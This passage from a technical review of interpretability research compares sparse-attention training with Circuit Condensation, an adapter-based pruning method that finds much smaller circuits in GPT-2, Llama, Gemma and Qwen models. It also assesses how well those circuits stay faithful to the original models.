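where τ is close to the original model's loss. The pressure to close links increases while the loss is below τ and eases when the loss goes above it.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Training on one H100 took 7 days for GPT-2 small and 14 days for OLMo-7B. When copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 small needed 61 heads to keep 90% of the logit difference, while the sparse version needed 9. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the original models' circuits.

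The reduction in heads is a better measure than the reduction in links, because closing gates removes links by definition. Even the comparison of heads may favour the sparse model, because Draye and colleagues ranked heads by ablating each one alone. This ranking works badly when heads can replace each other, as some in GPT-2 small can.

Circuits built from transcoder features often fail to explain how attention connects those features, and sparse attention also helps with this. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer passed through more than 40 heads in the original model and through five in the sparse model.

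The new circuits only partly match the old ones. The most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 small overlapped by 40–50%. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues wanted the model to reorganise its computation, so they don't regard this as a failure, but a circuit in the sparse version is weak evidence about the original.

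### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar instead concentrates one chosen behaviour and tries to keep the rest of the model as it was. Circuit Condensation, introduced in August 2026, leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to each of many weight matrices. The adapter has about 1–2% as many parameters as the model. Starting with every edge open, the method repeats four steps:

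1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the model, running through the remaining edges, matches the original model's output probabilities.
4. Test the result on held-out prompts. Accept it if accuracy is within 0.05 of the original, both for the circuit and for the adapted model with every edge open, and if perplexity on a separate set of 320 prompts has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise restore the previous edges and adapter, and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

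Ten accepted cuts of 30% would reduce GPT-2 small's graph from 2,041 edges to about 58, which is also the median size the method reached on the indirect object task. In step 3, Senthil Kumar avoids training the adapter on the right answers because it could then relearn the task through whatever path was left. Training it to match the original model's probabilities makes this less likely, but constrains only the outputs.

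He tested four behaviours in eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 4 billion parameters, and ran each of the 32 combinations three times. EAP-IG, the best published method for frozen circuits in this comparison, found circuits that were on average 8.1 times as large as the condensed ones. The condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations, and in one run the EAP-IG circuit was 316 times as large.

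| Behaviour | Average reduction from EAP-IG's circuit | Condensed circuits, smallest to largest model median |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7 times | 4 to 169 edges |
| Repeating a word that followed another earlier | 18.2 times | 3 to 404 edges |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 125 to 1,054 edges |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times | 3 to 1,877 edges |

One exception was Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, where the condensed circuit had 1,877 edges and the frozen one had 798. Accuracy on this task typically stayed perfect until the limit on perplexity stopped the pruning. A frozen search changes no weights, so the limit never applies. The other was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the condensed circuit had 453 edges and the frozen one had 240. Accuracy on this task can rise as the circuit shrinks, which makes it harder to decide when to stop the search.

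The average also depends on the two Gemma models, in which the perplexity limit rarely rejected a cut. Without them, the average reduction is 5.8 times. Condensed circuits weren't larger in bigger models. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but its condensed circuits were of similar size.

### Which part of the method does the work

When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times as large on average, and larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights rather than from a better search. The weights also have to change during pruning. Searching after ordinary fine-tuning on the task gave circuits 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones, and training the adapter with every edge open left attribution spread over about as many edges as before.

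The ranking of the edges also matters. With edges ranked at random, the loop ended with circuits a median of 50 times as large as with the original ranking. When the loop started with the highest-ranked edges, it never accepted a cut.

Gradual pruning matters most for the smallest circuits. Senthil Kumar tried to reach the same final sizes in fewer cuts, with up to 2,000 training steps after each cut. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, median accuracy was 0.97 with the full method, 0.45 with five cuts and 0.03 with one. Above 200 edges, five cuts did about as well as the full method.

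After the indirect object task was condensed, a frozen search found circuits for it that were a median of 16 times smaller than in the original model. The circuits for the other three behaviours were unchanged in size at the median, so the adapter doesn't simply make the whole model sparser.

The method still doesn't find the smallest possible circuits. Senthil Kumar also trained edge masks and an adapter together, without the loop. In 20 of the 32 combinations, no setting he tried met the limits on accuracy and perplexity. But five of the other 12 circuits were smaller than the condensed ones, including a five-edge circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

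### Testing every subset and every pair

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset of their edges, 5,952 in all. Eleven contained no smaller faithful circuit, which makes them subset-minimal. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when three were enough. The frozen circuits with matching accuracy had at least 68 edges, far too many for this test.

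Judging by the sizes he reports, 17 of the 19 circuits came from the Gemma models, so the result may not be typical. Larger condensed circuits probably contain more unnecessary edges. The median share of edges whose removal alone lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more ranged from 2.5% to 15% across the four behaviours, but it was 100% in circuits of up to eight edges.

He also tested whether edges interact, by removing each pair of edges in 48 circuits and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each edge alone. Suppose two edges form a single path that adds 4 to the right answer's lead. Removing either edge lowers the lead by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4, not 8. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, even those with only three edges, and an edge interacted with a median of 7.4 others.

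Interactions like these make a circuit harder to describe briefly, since a circuit of 58 edges has 1,653 pairs of edges. However, in 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Many of these may have a simple explanation, such as that both edges are on the same path, or that removing the first edge had already eliminated most of the right answer's lead.

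### Whether the small circuit still describes the original model

For the indirect object task, the frozen circuit needed 256 edges to match the accuracy of the condensed one. After retraining, 58 edges were enough, or five when the masks and adapter were trained together. A large frozen circuit may therefore reflect how ordinary training happened to distribute the computation, rather than how many parts the behaviour requires. But the smaller circuits belong to altered models, so they may not explain how the original works.

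The condensed circuits produce outputs close to the original model's. On the final test prompts, they gave the same answer as the original model a median of 96.5% of the time. The median KL divergence was 0.215, about what results when a circuit assigns 81% probability to a word to which the original model assigns 100%. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the frozen circuit.

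The circuits also predict the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar used the lead that a circuit gives the right answer to rank prompts by how likely the original was to get them wrong. In pairs with one prompt the original got right and one it got wrong, the condensed circuit had a smaller lead on the prompt the original got wrong about 89% of the time, compared with 65% for frozen circuits cut to the same number of edges. The condensed circuit did better in 10 of 11 cases, all on agreement or word repetition. Frozen circuits at their full working size scored 98%, but in four of the 11 cases they were the entire graph.

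This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the adapter was trained to reproduce the original model's probabilities. A separate small network trained to imitate the model could also match its answers and its uncertainty without sharing its mechanism.

Evidence is mixed on whether the condensed circuit uses the same parts as the original. A frozen circuit contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size, so the retrained model relies on edges that already mattered. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit uses 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The frozen circuit uses 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit lacks three of the eight backup name movers and all of the previous token heads, so it is at best part of the original mechanism.

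Senthil Kumar then swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which should change the answer if the published account is right. The swap changed the answer 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, 74% in the frozen circuit and 65% in unmodified GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit therefore fits the published algorithm better than the original model does, probably because the original also sends this information along other routes, which condensation has removed or made unnecessary.

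Counting edges also leaves out the computation inside the remaining nodes. Each MLP layer is a single node, and the adapter's largest individual changes were in the MLP layers. Specifying which 58 of GPT-2 small's 2,041 edges to keep takes about 376 bits, but the adapter that makes those edges sufficient has 2.36 million parameters, or about 38 million bits at 16 bits each. The adapter can't do the task by itself, since accuracy falls to chance or below when every edge is closed. Replacing the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers also reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance or worse. These tests show that the chosen edges are necessary, but they don't measure how much of the computation has moved into the nodes.

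The small circuits also depend on interchange ablation. With mean ablation, two of the circuits for Python documentation fell from near-perfect accuracy to zero. The adapted models differ from the originals outside the chosen behaviour. With every edge open, their perplexity on Wikipedia text was a median of 9% higher, and 1.7 times as high in the worst case. Even on harder versions of the indirect object prompts, performance got worse in three of the four model families.
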